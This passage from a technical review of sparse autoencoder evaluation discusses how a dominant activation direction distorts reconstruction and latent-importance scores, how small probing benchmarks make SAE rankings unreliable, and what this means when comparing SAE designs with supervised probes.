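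The comparison covers only half of SAEBench's probing datasets, and the researchers wrote their own version of the test. The result also depends on the layer. At layer 5, the sign dictionary was behind by three to seven points at every k, while at layer 19 it was about level, even at k = 1. All four tasks are probably easy to solve from words alone, so a word-count classifier, like the one in AxBench, would have been a useful third method to compare.

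### One direction with most of the variance

Reconstruction scores separated similar SAEs better than any other score in the audit, but massive activations can distort them. These are extremely large values that many language models produce in a few dimensions on a few tokens. They can cause a single direction, the first principal component, to contain nearly all the variance at a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this component contained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

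An SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, which makes its overall error look small. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

unexplained share outside the direction ≈ overall unexplained share / (1 − w)

In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance, and an SAE explains 99.6% of the total. The unexplained 0.4% lies almost entirely in the other 3%, so the SAE fails to explain about 13% of the variance outside the dominant direction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

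The same dominant direction distorts rankings of latents by importance, which researchers measure by setting a latent to zero and recording how much worse the model predicts text. An SAE can rebuild this direction from one latent that points along it, or from several that point partly elsewhere, as long as their other components cancel. Zeroing one of those several latents breaks the cancellation and makes predictions much worse, so these latents rank highest. But which latents combine in this way depends on the random starting point of training. In five strongly affected models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

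Delisle and Tan solve this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding latents partly aligned with that direction from the ranking worked about as well and needed no retraining.

The dominant direction hardly affects comparisons with probes. With 20 latents, removing it changed the average accuracy on four classification tasks by less than one percentage point in every model, although accuracy on single tasks changed by up to three points. The two Gemma 2 models, used in most of the probing comparisons, had the lowest values of w. Many public SAEs, including Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, also have nearly the same error with and without the dominant direction.

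Rankings of SAEs by reconstruction on a single model and layer also mostly stay the same, because the formula divides every SAE's error by the same 1 − w. They can change when one SAE treats the dominant direction differently from the others. When Delisle and Tan rescaled Qwen's activations to equalise the variance across directions, the new SAE's error outside the dominant direction fell by 39%, but its overall error more than doubled. Comparing variance explained across models or layers is less reliable, because w can vary widely. In Pythia-1.4B, it falls from 0.93 at layer 12 to 0.11 at the last layer.

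### From a handful of datasets to 113

SAEBench's probing test uses only a handful of datasets, so an SAE can score highest just because it happens to suit those tasks. Chanin's repeated runs include an example, which he does not discuss. He tested two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 latents and the other with about 65,000.

| Accuracy | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE | Difference |
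|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench's own datasets, k = 1 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.034 |
| SAEBench's own datasets, k = 2 | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.031 |
| SAEBench's own datasets, k = 5 | 0.871 | 0.852 | 0.019 |
| 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.000 |
| 113 datasets, k = 2 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.002 |
| 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.806 | 0.800 | 0.006 |

Each score is an average over five runs, so the smaller SAE's lead of about three points on SAEBench's datasets is not due to random variation between runs. However, the lead almost disappears on the larger collection. Only testing on more datasets, rather than repeating runs, can show whether a result holds for other attributes.

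This comparison covers only one pair of SAEs, and the two tests also train their probes differently. But the small test was also unreliable in Chanin's other experiments. For the four similar Matryoshka variants, its one-latent and ten-latent rankings had a correlation of −0.4. A lead of two or three points on the small test is therefore weak evidence that a new SAE represents attributes better in general.

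### Consequences for probes and for SAE designs

The main results in favour of probes do not depend on the discredited scores. Kantamneni and colleagues compared AUC on the 113 datasets, and the harmful-intent studies and AxBench used their own tests. Chanin's noise figures for the 113 datasets come from a different model and measure accuracy rather than AUC, so they don't give exact error margins for the earlier comparison. But nothing in the audit suggests that the comparison's result was due to noise. On SAEBench's version of RAVEL, the supervised method leads the SAE by 0.16, which is 40 times the smallest reliable difference for Disentangle and twice that for Cause.

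The results from random and untrained dictionaries don't help the case for SAEs either. They weaken the argument that an SAE has found the model's features because it scores well, an argument that doesn't apply where an SAE has lost to a probe.

Rankings among SAE designs are less reliable. Any ranking that relies on SCR or TPP is too unreliable to use, and so are differences of a few hundredths from single runs of SAEBench's own probing test. Matryoshka SAEs led on all three, so they lose part of the evidence in their favor. But they also led on RAVEL and on absorption, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they matched known features best on SynthSAEBench.

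Even that last result depends on how researchers train the SAEs and measure success. When Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on SynthSAEBench data, the Matryoshka SAE came last. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.31 for Matryoshka and 0.64 for TopK. With 100 active latents, it was 0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.83 for TopK. They used their own training settings, and their measure averages over the true features instead of the latents. Either difference could explain the reversal. They recommend training the partly random versions alongside any new SAE, with the same data and several random seeds, and reporting the gap on each test separately, so that claims about new designs are easier to check.
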